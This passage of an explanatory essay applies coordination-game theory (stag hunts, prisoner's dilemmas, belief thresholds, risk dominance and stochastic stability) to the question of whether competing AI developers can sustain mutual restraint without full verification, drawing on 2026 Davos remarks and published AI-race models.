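# How shared expectations can sustain restraint among AI developers who cannot fully monitor one another

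## Coordination games and why expectations decide their outcome

A handful of companies are competing to build more capable AI systems, and some of their leaders have said they would rather go slower if the others did too. Whether they actually slow down depends largely on what each company expects the rest to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes fairly precisely when expectations alone can sustain restraint (holding back or slowing development) and when they leave everyone racing (advancing as fast as possible).

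On 20 January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, spoke together at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggested that a "slightly slower pace" might help society get AI right, and added that this "would require some coordination". Amodei, who expects AI to overtake people sooner than Hassabis does, said he preferred Hassabis's timelines. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, Amodei replied that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. But he was "very confident that we can work out" the competition between himself and Hassabis.

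The same week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. Robert Wright, in a newsletter that the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces, remarked that this was pretty easy to say, since nobody expects all the other players to be willing any time soon.

Accounts of the week differ on who said "I would prefer that." *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), and Transformer's newsletter report *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attribute the line to Amodei, as agreement with Hassabis. The Forum's machine-generated transcript and the one Gee (2026) published in *Letters #314/315* attribute it to Hassabis. If the transcripts are right, the evidence for Amodei's own preference is his remark about timelines. Either way, Amodei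 made clear that he was held back by others' unwillingness to slow down too.

### Two developers and a threshold

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A player's best response is a choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do or what the player believes they will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes this in terms of regret, since nobody would have benefited by switching alone. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who switched alone would end up worse off, so players still prefer to keep their choices when they are slightly unsure what the others will do.

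Take two developers, A and B, who each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. The payoffs stand for everything a developer cares about, profit and safety together. These are A's (B's are the mirror image):

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

If both developers show restraint, they share the market with little risk of disaster, and each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it takes the lead but also creates the danger, and gets 3, while the other loses the market, still faces the danger, and gets 0. These payoffs are invented, and people disagree about whether real AI competition resembles them.

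Both matched outcomes are strict equilibria. If both developers are restraining, one that switched to racing would drop from 4 to 3. If both are racing, one that switched to restraint would drop from 2 to 0. So once both developers expect one of these outcomes, each does best by acting as expected. A game like this, with several equilibria in which each party wants to match what it expects the others to do, is a coordination game. This version is also called a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave and catch a small animal alone.

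How sure of B does A have to be? Let p be the probability that A gives to B restraining.

- If A restrains, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it expects 4p.
- If A races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, so it expects 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p.
- Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, so when 3p > 2, so when p > 2/3.

The belief threshold, the probability of the other party's restraint at which restraint and racing are equally good choices, is therefore 2/3. Above it, restraint is the better choice. At p = 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. At p = 0.75, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so A restrains. A's values and B's actual plans are the same in both cases, and only A's expectation about B differs.

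The same threshold can be found by comparing A's losses from the two mistakes it could make. If A races when B restrains, it loses 1, because it gets 3 instead of 4. If A restrains when B races, it loses 2, because it gets 0 instead of 2. The second loss is twice the first, so A needs to think B is at least twice as likely to restrain as to race before it restrains. In general, the threshold is the loss from restraining when the rival races, divided by the sum of the two losses. If A has no idea what B will do and treats both choices as equally likely, it should race, which is what theorists mean when they call racing the risk-dominant choice here.

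In a third equilibrium, each developer restrains with probability exactly 2/3 and is indifferent between restraining and racing. This equilibrium isn't strict, and if either developer's belief about the other shifts even slightly, that developer will choose restraint or racing outright. It would also be a bad outcome, because with both developers randomising independently, one restrains while the other races four times in nine.

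### Where no belief helps

If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint is still worth 4p to A, while racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. Racing is therefore worth 2 − p more than restraint, which is at least 1 because p can't exceed 1. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining, so there is no belief threshold above which restraint is the better choice. Both developers race and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 4 they would each get if both restrained.

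This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first tested the game experimentally in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

People who write about AI readily invoke the prisoner's dilemma. Transformer, reporting on Davos, described the executives as trapped in one because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so unilaterally. That description fits the stag hunt equally well. In both games, a developer that expects its rival to race will race too. The games differ only in what a developer does when it is sure its rival will show restraint.

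Hassabis's "I think so" doesn't settle which game he is in either. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause that everyone else was willing to join. That question compares both restraining with both racing, 4 against 2, and restraint is better in both games. To distinguish the games, Chang would have had to ask whether Google DeepMind would stay paused if its rivals had already stopped and could not start again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the answer depends on how dangerous the next step is. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further scaling, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, and when the risk is high it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops.

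The difference matters for Amodei's complaint about enforceable agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to restrain is worthless without a penalty behind it. A penalty of 2 on any developer that raced alone would reduce the 5 to 3 and return the two developers to the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, they need no penalty, only enough confidence that the other will do what it said, though that confidence may be just as hard to secure. The change from one game to the other is also fairly gradual. With a payoff of 3.8 for racing alone, the game is still a stag hunt, but the threshold rises to about 0.91, and few developers are likely to be that sure of a competitor.

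### How expectations settle on one outcome

However carefully developer A reasons from the payoffs, it can conclude only that it should show restraint if B will, and B can conclude only that it should if A will. Something other than the payoffs has to determine which of the two equilibria they reach.

Precedent is the most ordinary possible source of shared expectations. If both developers held back last time and each saw the other do it, the easiest guess for each is that the other will hold back again, and acting on that guess makes it true. A history of racing works the same way, and that is the history AI developers actually have. In the joint session at Davos, a few minutes before he wished for a slower pace, Hassabis told Amodei and the audience that Google was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly". A rival trying to estimate p from that session could use both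 remarks, but only the one about shipping described something already happening.

People with no history to guide them can still coordinate on whatever stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement and could not talk. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Grand Central's only particular merit as a meeting place was that each person guessed the other would think of it. Outcomes that draw expectations this way are now called focal points.

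Schelling also used the idea to explain limits in war, and his example of poison gas applies well to AI. Both sides can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" raises the question of how much, and where. A full pause has the same advantage over Hassabis's "slightly slower pace", which two well-meaning companies could interpret differently while each suspected the other of cheating. An event can also be a focal point. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed that labs share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that he also proposed that the frontier labs could coordinate a slowdown if major risks came to light. The body's findings would give developers a conspicuous moment at which to expect one another to slow down.

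The philosopher David Lewis turned these ideas into a theory of social convention in his book *Convention* (1969). *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, an economist's account, traces Lewis's ideas to Schelling's work on games of pure coordination. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group, like driving on the left. Shevchenko, in a draft on the history of the concept, describes Lewis's conventions as equilibria sustained by common knowledge and precedent: people conform because they expect others to, they expect this because others have conformed before, and everyone knows that everyone else knows this. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), a philosophical note, Lewis's account is still arguably the received view.

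Lewis required that at a convention nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or somebody else, had acted differently. In the running example, both developers restraining meets this condition, since A wants to restrain and also wants B to restrain. Both racing does not, because A would get 3 instead of 2 if B alone stopped racing. Both racing is still an equilibrium, but each developer wishes the other would leave it, whereas people who drive on the left want other drivers to stay on the left. Lewis also wanted a convention to have an alternative that would have worked in the same way, as driving on the right would. Racing is a poor candidate for that, so restraint would be a convention only in a loose sense. Since each developer benefits from the other's restraint, it has a motive to talk its rival into restraint whatever it plans to do itself, which gives the rival a reason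 to discount the talk.

### What a developer can be unsure of

The single number p hides three separate doubts, and they call for different evidence.

A developer can be unsure what its rival will do even when both have the same payoffs. The rival may be undecided, or may have settled on the other equilibrium.

A party can also be unsure what kind of rival it faces. B might get 5 from racing alone, and so race no matter what. Trust here means the probability a party gives to its rival being willing to restrain if others do, and p cannot be higher than this. If A's trust in B is 0.6, p is at most 0.6, which is below the threshold even if every willing rival is guaranteed to restrain. If trust is 0.8, A still needs to think that a willing B would restrain at least five times in six. Amodei sounded sure that Hassabis was willing, but quite unsure that the "geopolitical adversaries" were. His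 insistence on enforcement suggests he feared that they would race even if they expected restraint from him.

A developer can also be unsure what its rival believes. Suppose A knows that B has stag-hunt payoffs and that B puts the chance of A's restraint at 0.6. B will race, since 0.6 is below the 2/3 threshold for restraint, and A should therefore race too. Neither developer is reckless, and neither has misread the other's values. A would have benefited from convincing B that it was more likely to show restraint. Watching B's data centres would not have helped much, at least before the choice.

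In the broad sense, an equilibrium is belief-based if a party's restraint is its best choice only because it believes the others will also restrain. The plainest case is the equilibrium in the running example where both parties restrain. Specialists in repeated games, where the same parties meet repeatedly, use the term more narrowly. For them, a belief-based strategy is best only given a party's estimate of what the other has seen, while a belief-free strategy is best whatever the other has seen. Even a belief-free strategy depends on belief in the broad sense, because each party has to expect the other to keep following its strategy.

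When evidence is imperfect, each party may be unsure what the other has seen. Partial monitoring means evidence about others' conduct that is noisy, late, incomplete or visible to only some of the parties, such as a rumour about a training run or a model release that reveals months-old work. Verification means evidence reliable and timely enough that a party need not rely on its prior belief about the other. A belief about another party can be called checkable if evidence could show it to be false in time for the holder to act on it. Checkable beliefs fall between having no evidence and having verification. For example, a developer can check the belief that B has not released a new model this quarter, but mostly cannot check the belief that B would stop if it saw real danger until the danger arrives.

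The words "in time" matter in that definition. Suppose the payoffs in the running example build up evenly over ten months, B either restrains or races throughout, and A finds out which after two months. If A starts with restraint and B turns out to be racing, A gets nothing for two months and then races for eight, for a payoff of 1.6 instead of 0. Misplaced trust now lowers A's payoff by 0.4 instead of 2, and the threshold falls from 2/3 to 2/7. If A finds out only after the full ten months, the threshold is back at 2/3, however accurate the information is.

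## Whether competition among AI developers is a coordination game

The payoffs in the running example took for granted the point about AI that people dispute most, which is that a developer sure of its rival's restraint would restrain too and not grab the lead. Anyone who calls the competition a coordination game is making three claims about each developer:

1. It prefers joint restraint to joint racing.
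2. It prefers joint restraint to racing alone.
3. It prefers joining a race to being left behind.

If all three claims are true, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria. The claim about racing while others hold back needs the most scrutiny because it is the only one that fails in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A race with a risk of disaster

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 6 if both show restraint. If either races, there is a probability d of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If no disaster happens, a lone racer gets 10 and the other developer gets 1, but if both race, each gets 5. These payoffs are also invented, but they explicitly include the risk of disaster.

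Racing alone is worth 10(1 − d) on average, which beats 6 whenever d is below 0.4. Below that level the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a coordination game. The belief threshold follows from the same comparison as before, with p again standing for the probability that the rival restrains:

- Restraint is worth 6p + (1 − d)(1 − p).
- Racing is worth 10(1 − d)p + 5(1 − d)(1 − p).
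- Restraint is better when 6dp > 4(1 − d), so when p > 2(1 − d)/(3d).

| Probability of disaster, d | Racing alone | Joint racing | Left behind | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 3.5 | 0.7 | none |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

More danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because a developer gives up less by holding back and loses more by racing alone. Once d passes about 0.57, the threshold drops below one half and restraint becomes the risk-dominant choice.

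Developers who disagree about d therefore think they are playing different games. Say A puts d at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.3. A would restrain if it were even 45% sure that B would, but B would race even if it were certain that A would restrain. If A knows B's estimate, it has to expect B to race, so it races too, because racing then gets it 2 and restraint only 0.4. Each would have been better off, by its own estimate, with the 6 from joint restraint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that less cautious companies see less downside to racing, so cautious companies expect less restraint in return. With more firms, even two that agree about the risk can come to doubt each other.

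### Whether everyone would rather go slower

The claim that developers prefer joint restraint to joint racing looks like the safest of the three. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei publicly advocated slowing the frontier so that safety research could catch up, and that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Firms may have reasons other than concern for the public. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, a political economist who heads the policy school UChicago Harris, said that firms may back industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to match their rivals (UChicago Harris 2026). Critics suspect that such rules would mostly protect the firms already in front. The motive doesn't matter for the game, because a firm that wants a slowdown to protect its market share still prefers joint restraint to joint racing.

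The claim can fail. The example assumes that joint racers get less than joint restrainers even without a disaster, which might be true if racing were mostly wasteful duplication. But suppose faster progress enlarged the market enough to give joint racers 8 each. Developers who saw AI this way would prefer racing together to restraining together at any d below 0.25, so they would have no problem for coordination to solve.

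### Whether a developer would race alone

Several authors think racing is the better choice whatever rivals do. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, models states and laboratories together and warns that the race may become a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, Young proposes changing the payoffs through audits, shared research and automatic sanctions. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats the advantage of racing as an established feature of AI development. Dasdan's evidence is that development has accelerated despite researchers' warnings, and that Russia and Ukraine went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons.

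Neither observation shows that a developer does better by racing alone than by joining the others in restraint. Developers in a stag hunt also accelerate if they expect one another to. Two armies already at war are a poor model for companies, because each army gains directly from the other's defeat.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, a research organisation, are less committed to the prisoner's dilemma than their title suggests. In their model, exactly one of two countries will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. That country gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Each is equally likely to be first if they go at the same speed, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance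 falls to x. Any acceleration adds a danger that lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c from the danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a coordination game if c is 3. The belief threshold in that coordination game is the gain divided by c, which is again 2/3.

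Abraham and colleagues also consider what the countries earn before AGI arrives, which probably matters even more to companies. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and each side picks one speed and keeps to it. With the danger set at 3, joint restraint stops being an equilibrium if a lone accelerator earns more than about 0.11 extra per round. That is small next to a prize of 10, but it adds up over the roughly nine rounds that pass, on average, without AGI. A company that would hold back from the final step for fear of disaster may therefore still accelerate through the earlier steps for the revenue.

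*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is a stag hunt. In its model, nothing changes if both sides pause, and a side that builds superintelligence alone either wins or dooms everybody. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is worse than a joint pause once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The paper argues that an agreement should be possible given how seriously some laboratory heads say they take the risk.

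In this model, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect the answer, because a rival that has also paused can't win. This is surprising, since people who favour racing talk mostly about the danger of losing. In the RAND model the fear of losing does matter, because B is part of the gain from accelerating. The difference is that restraint means stopping in this model and slowing down in the RAND model. When both sides only slow down, one of them still comes second, and the fear of that can tempt a party to break the agreement. The same fear gives a party no reason to break an agreement to stop, provided it believes the other side has really stopped.

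A lot also depends on how much of the disaster a developer counts as its own loss. The worked example gives a disaster the value 0, as if the firm only went out of business. A developer that valued it at −10, because its leaders care about other people or expect to die in it, would stop wanting to race alone at d = 0.2 instead of 0.4. At −30, it would stop at 0.1. By contrast, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe companies that deploy systems nobody has properly checked, keeping the gains while the rest of society carries the risk. If half of all disasters hurt only outsiders, racing alone in the example stays attractive until d reaches 0.8. Askell and colleagues add that a company can't pay out more than it has, so liability for a very large catastrophe may not deter it much.

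Some writers think the prize for winning is so large that such calculations hardly matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this prize a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would confer such an advantage and so make arms control unstable. In the example, if the lone racer's prize rises from 10 to 60, racing alone beats joint restraint until d reaches 0.9. The possibility of so large a prize is probably the best reason to doubt that AI competition is a coordination game. But to win it, one developer would have to pull far ahead and stay there. Askell and colleagues, who take a first-mover advantage as their working assumption, concede that there may not be one, since later entrants can copy the leader's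 research and learn from its mistakes. The winner would also have to control what it had built, and the people who expect the most powerful systems often doubt that it could.

Whether competition among AI developers is a coordination game probably depends on how dangerous each step is, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Few laboratories would hold back a routine model release just because their rivals had. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, restraint becomes the only equilibrium when the risk is high enough.

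### Why firms join a race they would rather not have

Few people dispute that a developer would rather join a race than be left behind. OpenAI, presenting the paper by Askell and colleagues, said that many companies believe they can't put safety first because others might beat them to market. The risk of a shared disaster does little to weaken this motive, because the disaster would also harm a firm that stayed out. In the example, a firm left behind gets 1 − d and a firm that joins gets 5(1 − d), so joining is five times as good for any d below 1.

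*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this problem with firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI now has negative value to them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. The same is true in the example if a disaster counts as −10 and d is 0.5, since joining the race is then worth −2.5 and watching the rival race alone is worth −4.5.

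In *The Suicide Region*, Tan models the United States and China and reaches a similarly bleak conclusion, that even smaller disasters along the way would not deter them. As a remedy, Tan proposes making developers privately liable above a certain threshold.

In principle, there are two ways out of this trap. One is that a second racer might add a great deal of danger. If it raised d from 0.5 to 0.65 in the last example, joining would be worth −4.75, slightly worse than staying out, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. The other is that losing might not be so bad if the winner is careful. In 2018 OpenAI publicly committed to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before it did. A company that meant this would not mind losing to such a project, though it would have to judge for itself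 which projects qualified.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer course, because its competitors respond by slowing down too. In a simple prisoner's dilemma, that commitment would be useless because the rival races regardless. Here, firms choose how fast to go, so they can respond to a rival's restraint by slowing down somewhat. This doesn't guarantee a separate equilibrium in which everyone is safe.

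### An early model with little room for expectations

The best-known early model of an AI race has no such choice between two outcomes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models n teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

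When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team in the symmetric equilibrium chooses safety level s = μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1, where μ is the maximum capability, e is the teams' enmity and n is the number of teams. Two teams with μ = 1 and maximum enmity choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

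The result that drew attention was that information raises the chance of disaster. If two hostile teams know nothing about either team's capability, they can't tell when the race is close, and the chance of disaster is one half. It rises to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, and is also two thirds if both teams know both capabilities. With full information, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, so a leader only 0.1 ahead of a hostile rival takes almost no precautions.

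This doesn't mean that developers shouldn't watch one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, not whether they are holding back. Each team already knows what strategy the others will follow, and because the analysis looks for one symmetric equilibrium in each case, there is no better equilibrium for more information to move them to. In a coordination game, evidence that a rival is showing restraint can raise p above the threshold. The result still matters here because the same disclosure, such as a benchmark result, may reveal both a rival's capability and its restraint, and a developer may be more frightened to learn that a rival is close behind than reassured to learn that it is behaving well.

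### Five ways to make restraint easier

Askell and colleagues start from a general payoff table like the one in the running example and derive five factors that favour cooperation. They use "cooperation" to mean responsible development, not an end to competition. One factor is p, the confidence that others will cooperate, which they call trust. The other four factors are higher payoffs for joint restraint and for being left behind, and lower payoffs for racing alone and for racing together.

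When d is 0.5 in the disaster example, those four payoffs are 6, 0.5, 5 and 2.5. Changing any one of them by one point in the direction that favors restraint lowers the belief threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A one-point payment to a firm that held back and lost would therefore help as much as a one-point fine on a firm that raced alone.

Compensating the firm left behind cannot turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. At d = 0.3, racing alone is worth 7 and joint restraint 6, so a lone racer does better however much the other firm is compensated. The game changes only if the reward for joint restraint rises or the reward for racing alone falls. Askell and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that anything that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse. Policymakers who don't know which game developers are in should therefore start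 by reducing the gain from racing alone. Legal liability is an obvious way to do this, provided it takes effect before a catastrophe.

Their definition of a collective action problem also explains some of the confusion over names. In the older definition they cite, each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Their own definition requires only that each party does better by not cooperating given what it expects the others to do, so it covers both games. Much writing about the AI race uses the term "collective action problem", which leaves open whether the developers need penalties or reassurance.

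### More firms, unequal firms and rival states

A third or fourth firm makes racing alone more tempting, because the lone racer takes business from more rivals and would get a smaller share if every firm showed restraint. If firms in the disaster example split a market worth 12 and a lone racer still gets 10, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at d = 0.4 with two firms, 0.6 with three, and 0.76 with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those firms from safety to speed.

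It is also harder for a firm to be confident enough to restrain when it has more rivals. If the two-firm payoffs still apply at d = 0.5 and a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, a firm with four rivals needs to be two-thirds sure that all four will restrain. If it thinks they decide independently, it has to be about 90% sure of each one. Rivals who watch one another don't decide independently, which may help, but may also hurt because one defection could trigger the rest.

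Unequal positions can put two firms in different games even when they agree about the danger. Suppose joint restraint would preserve the leader's larger share, giving it 8 and the follower 4. If either could get 10 by racing alone, the leader prefers joint restraint once d exceeds 0.2, but the follower does so only above 0.6. The follower sees a pause that the leader considers prudent as an agreement to stay behind. If the follower is too far back to overtake and could get only 5 by racing alone, it too prefers joint restraint above 0.2. Restraint may therefore be hardest to sustain when the follower is just close enough to overtake during the leader's pause. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder between close frontrunners, because each has more to gain from racing while the other holds back.

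Rivalry between states can remove even developers' preference for joint restraint over joint racing. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, by the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Suppose two American developers trust each other completely, but an equally advanced Chinese developer will race whatever they do. If the American developers hold back, they face the disaster anyway and fall behind as well, so an agreement between them is worth less to them than racing. Amodei described roughly this position at Davos.

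An outsider prevents a coordination game between two leading developers only if it is level with them and determined to race. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is neither really a race nor worth running. Abraham and colleagues think the United States and China could be in a coordination game if both came to believe that the risks outweighed the advantage of being first, and if each could verify what the other was doing. If the outsider is a year behind, the two leaders can hold back for part of that year without being overtaken, so they have a coordination game of their own until it catches up.

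## When restraint holds without verification

Two developers in a coordination game can sustain joint restraint even if neither can see what the other is doing, as long as nothing disturbs it too much. One of them might be tempted to race, begin to doubt the other, or start racing by accident, and game theorists have a different test of stability for each case. In the running example, each developer gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Joint restraint withstands temptation, but doubt and accidents threaten it more than they threaten joint racing.

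### Temptation, doubt and accidents

Joint restraint is a strict equilibrium because a developer that switched on its own would be worse off, so neither is tempted to switch. This is true even if nobody inspects anything. Strictness is the weakest sense in which restraint can be stable without verification, and it doesn't account for how sure each developer must be that the other will hold back. Joint restraint would still be strict if a lone racer got 3.99, but each developer would then need to be 99.5% sure of its rival's restraint. Theorists have devised many refinements of Nash equilibrium to rule out fragile equilibria. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, points out that the traditional refinements take players' beliefs as given, so they can't choose between two strict equilibria.

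In a 1995 paper, the economists Stephen Morris, Rafael Rob and Hyun Song Shin proposed a measure of how much the parties to an equilibrium can doubt each other and still play their parts. In a two-party game, an equilibrium is p-dominant if each party's choice is a best response whenever that party thinks the other will play its part with probability at least p. Every Nash equilibrium is 1-dominant, and a strict one is also p-dominant for some p below 1. The lower p can go, the more doubt the parties can have. For joint restraint in the running example, the lowest p is the belief threshold of 2/3. For joint racing it is 1/3, so a developer would go on racing even if it thought its rival was 60% likely to restrain.

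Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), compares the two equilibria by the expected payoff of each choice when the other developer is equally likely to restrain or race. In the running example, that payoff is 2 for restraint and 2.5 for racing, so racing is risk-dominant even though joint restraint has twice the payoff of joint racing.

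When the parties' payoffs differ, Harsanyi and Selten's definition multiplies what each party would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In the running example, the products are 1 × 1 for joint restraint and 2 × 2 for joint racing. If B feared a disaster so much that it would lose 5 by leaving joint restraint, the products would be 5 and 4, and joint restraint would be risk-dominant. But A would still have to be two-thirds sure of B's restraint to show restraint itself, so an equilibrium can be risk-dominant in an unequal pair even when one party is reluctant to choose it.

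Harsanyi and Selten thought that when the two criteria conflict, players should choose the equilibrium that pays everyone more. Harsanyi later changed his mind. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes him saying in 1995 that he would "use only risk dominance" and that an argument by Robert Aumann about promises had persuaded him.

Stochastic stability tests how well an equilibrium withstands accidents. The concept comes from two 1993 papers, one by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and the other by Peyton Young. In their models, the members of a population play a game repeatedly, usually choosing what would have worked best against recent play but occasionally making a mistake or experimenting. Eventually enough mistakes coincide to tip the population out of any equilibrium. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if, in the long run, the population still spends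 a substantial share of its time there even as mistakes become increasingly rare. In a symmetric game with two choices and a reasonably large population, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

Suppose ten developers deal with one another in random pairs. Each looks at how many of the ten restrained last time and makes the best choice given that number, but one time in ten it does the opposite by mistake. If all ten are restraining, four simultaneous mistakes bring the share of restrainers down to 60%, below the threshold at which restraint is the best choice, and everyone races in the next round. That happens about once in 78 rounds. Getting from racing back to restraint takes seven simultaneous mistakes, which happens about once in 110,000 rounds, so the developers spend almost all of their time racing.

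If mistakes happen one time in a hundred, though, joint restraint lasts about 500,000 rounds on average. Developers who make a few major decisions a year would never reach the long run in which racing wins, so they could rely on restraint. Stochastic stability is therefore a poor way to predict what a small industry will do, but it shows which equilibrium is easier to leave by accident.

Restraint is much harder to sustain if a single racer is enough to make everyone else race. With five developers and mistakes one time in ten, joint restraint lasts only two or three rounds on average, and with mistakes one time in a hundred, it lasts about twenty. Once all five are racing, they return to joint restraint only if they all err in the same round. These calculations assume that developers respond mechanically to the last round. Developers might overlook a rival's lapse if they could tell it was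 a mistake.

### More than one rival

Doubt, like accidents, is a greater threat to restraint when there are more parties. If, as before, restraint is worthwhile only when all four of A's rivals also show restraint, and they choose independently, A has to be about 90% sure of each rival to choose restraint over racing. If A were only two-thirds sure of each, it would see just a 20% chance that all four would show restraint. The expected value of restraint would then be 0.8 for A, compared with 2.2 for racing.

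Independence is close to the worst assumption A could make here. If A knew nothing about how the four decisions were related, being 92% sure that each rival will hold back would still be enough, because if each has at most a one in twelve chance of not doing so, the chance that any of them doesn't is at most one in three. A can be less sure of each rival if they tend to act alike. Suppose there is an even chance that all four respond in the same way to a single event, such as a published safety finding, and that otherwise they decide independently. A then needs to be about 84% sure of each. If they are certain to act alike, 67% is enough, as with a single rival.

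A lower quorum helps more. It means that restraint is still worthwhile when some rivals race. The table assumes that rivals choose independently and that the payoffs are those of the running example, with "enough rivals restrain" in place of "the rival restrains".

| Rivals who must restrain | Confidence A needs in each |
|---|---|
| All 4 | 0.90 |
| At least 3 of 4 | 0.71 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 0.49 |

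If A can tolerate one racer, it needs little more confidence in each of four rivals than it would need in a single rival. If it can tolerate two, it can hold back even if it thinks each rival is slightly more likely to race than not. A might tolerate a lone racer if that racer is far behind, or if one developer racing adds little danger.

However, correlation between rivals' choices can reduce the chance of reaching a quorum that is below 100%. If A needs three of its four rivals to show restraint and is 90% sure of each, the chance of reaching the quorum is 95% if they choose independently, but only 90% if they all move together.

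A lower quorum can also make racing more tempting. If it takes two racers to create the danger, a developer that races alone gets the market without the danger. Its payoff may well rise from 3 to more than 4, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The lower quorum therefore helps only if racing alone isn't attractive.

### Restraint in the laboratory

The main experimental evidence about group size comes from the minimum-effort game. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes a version played by groups of 14 to 16 people. In each round, everyone chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. Each person received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a person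 who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

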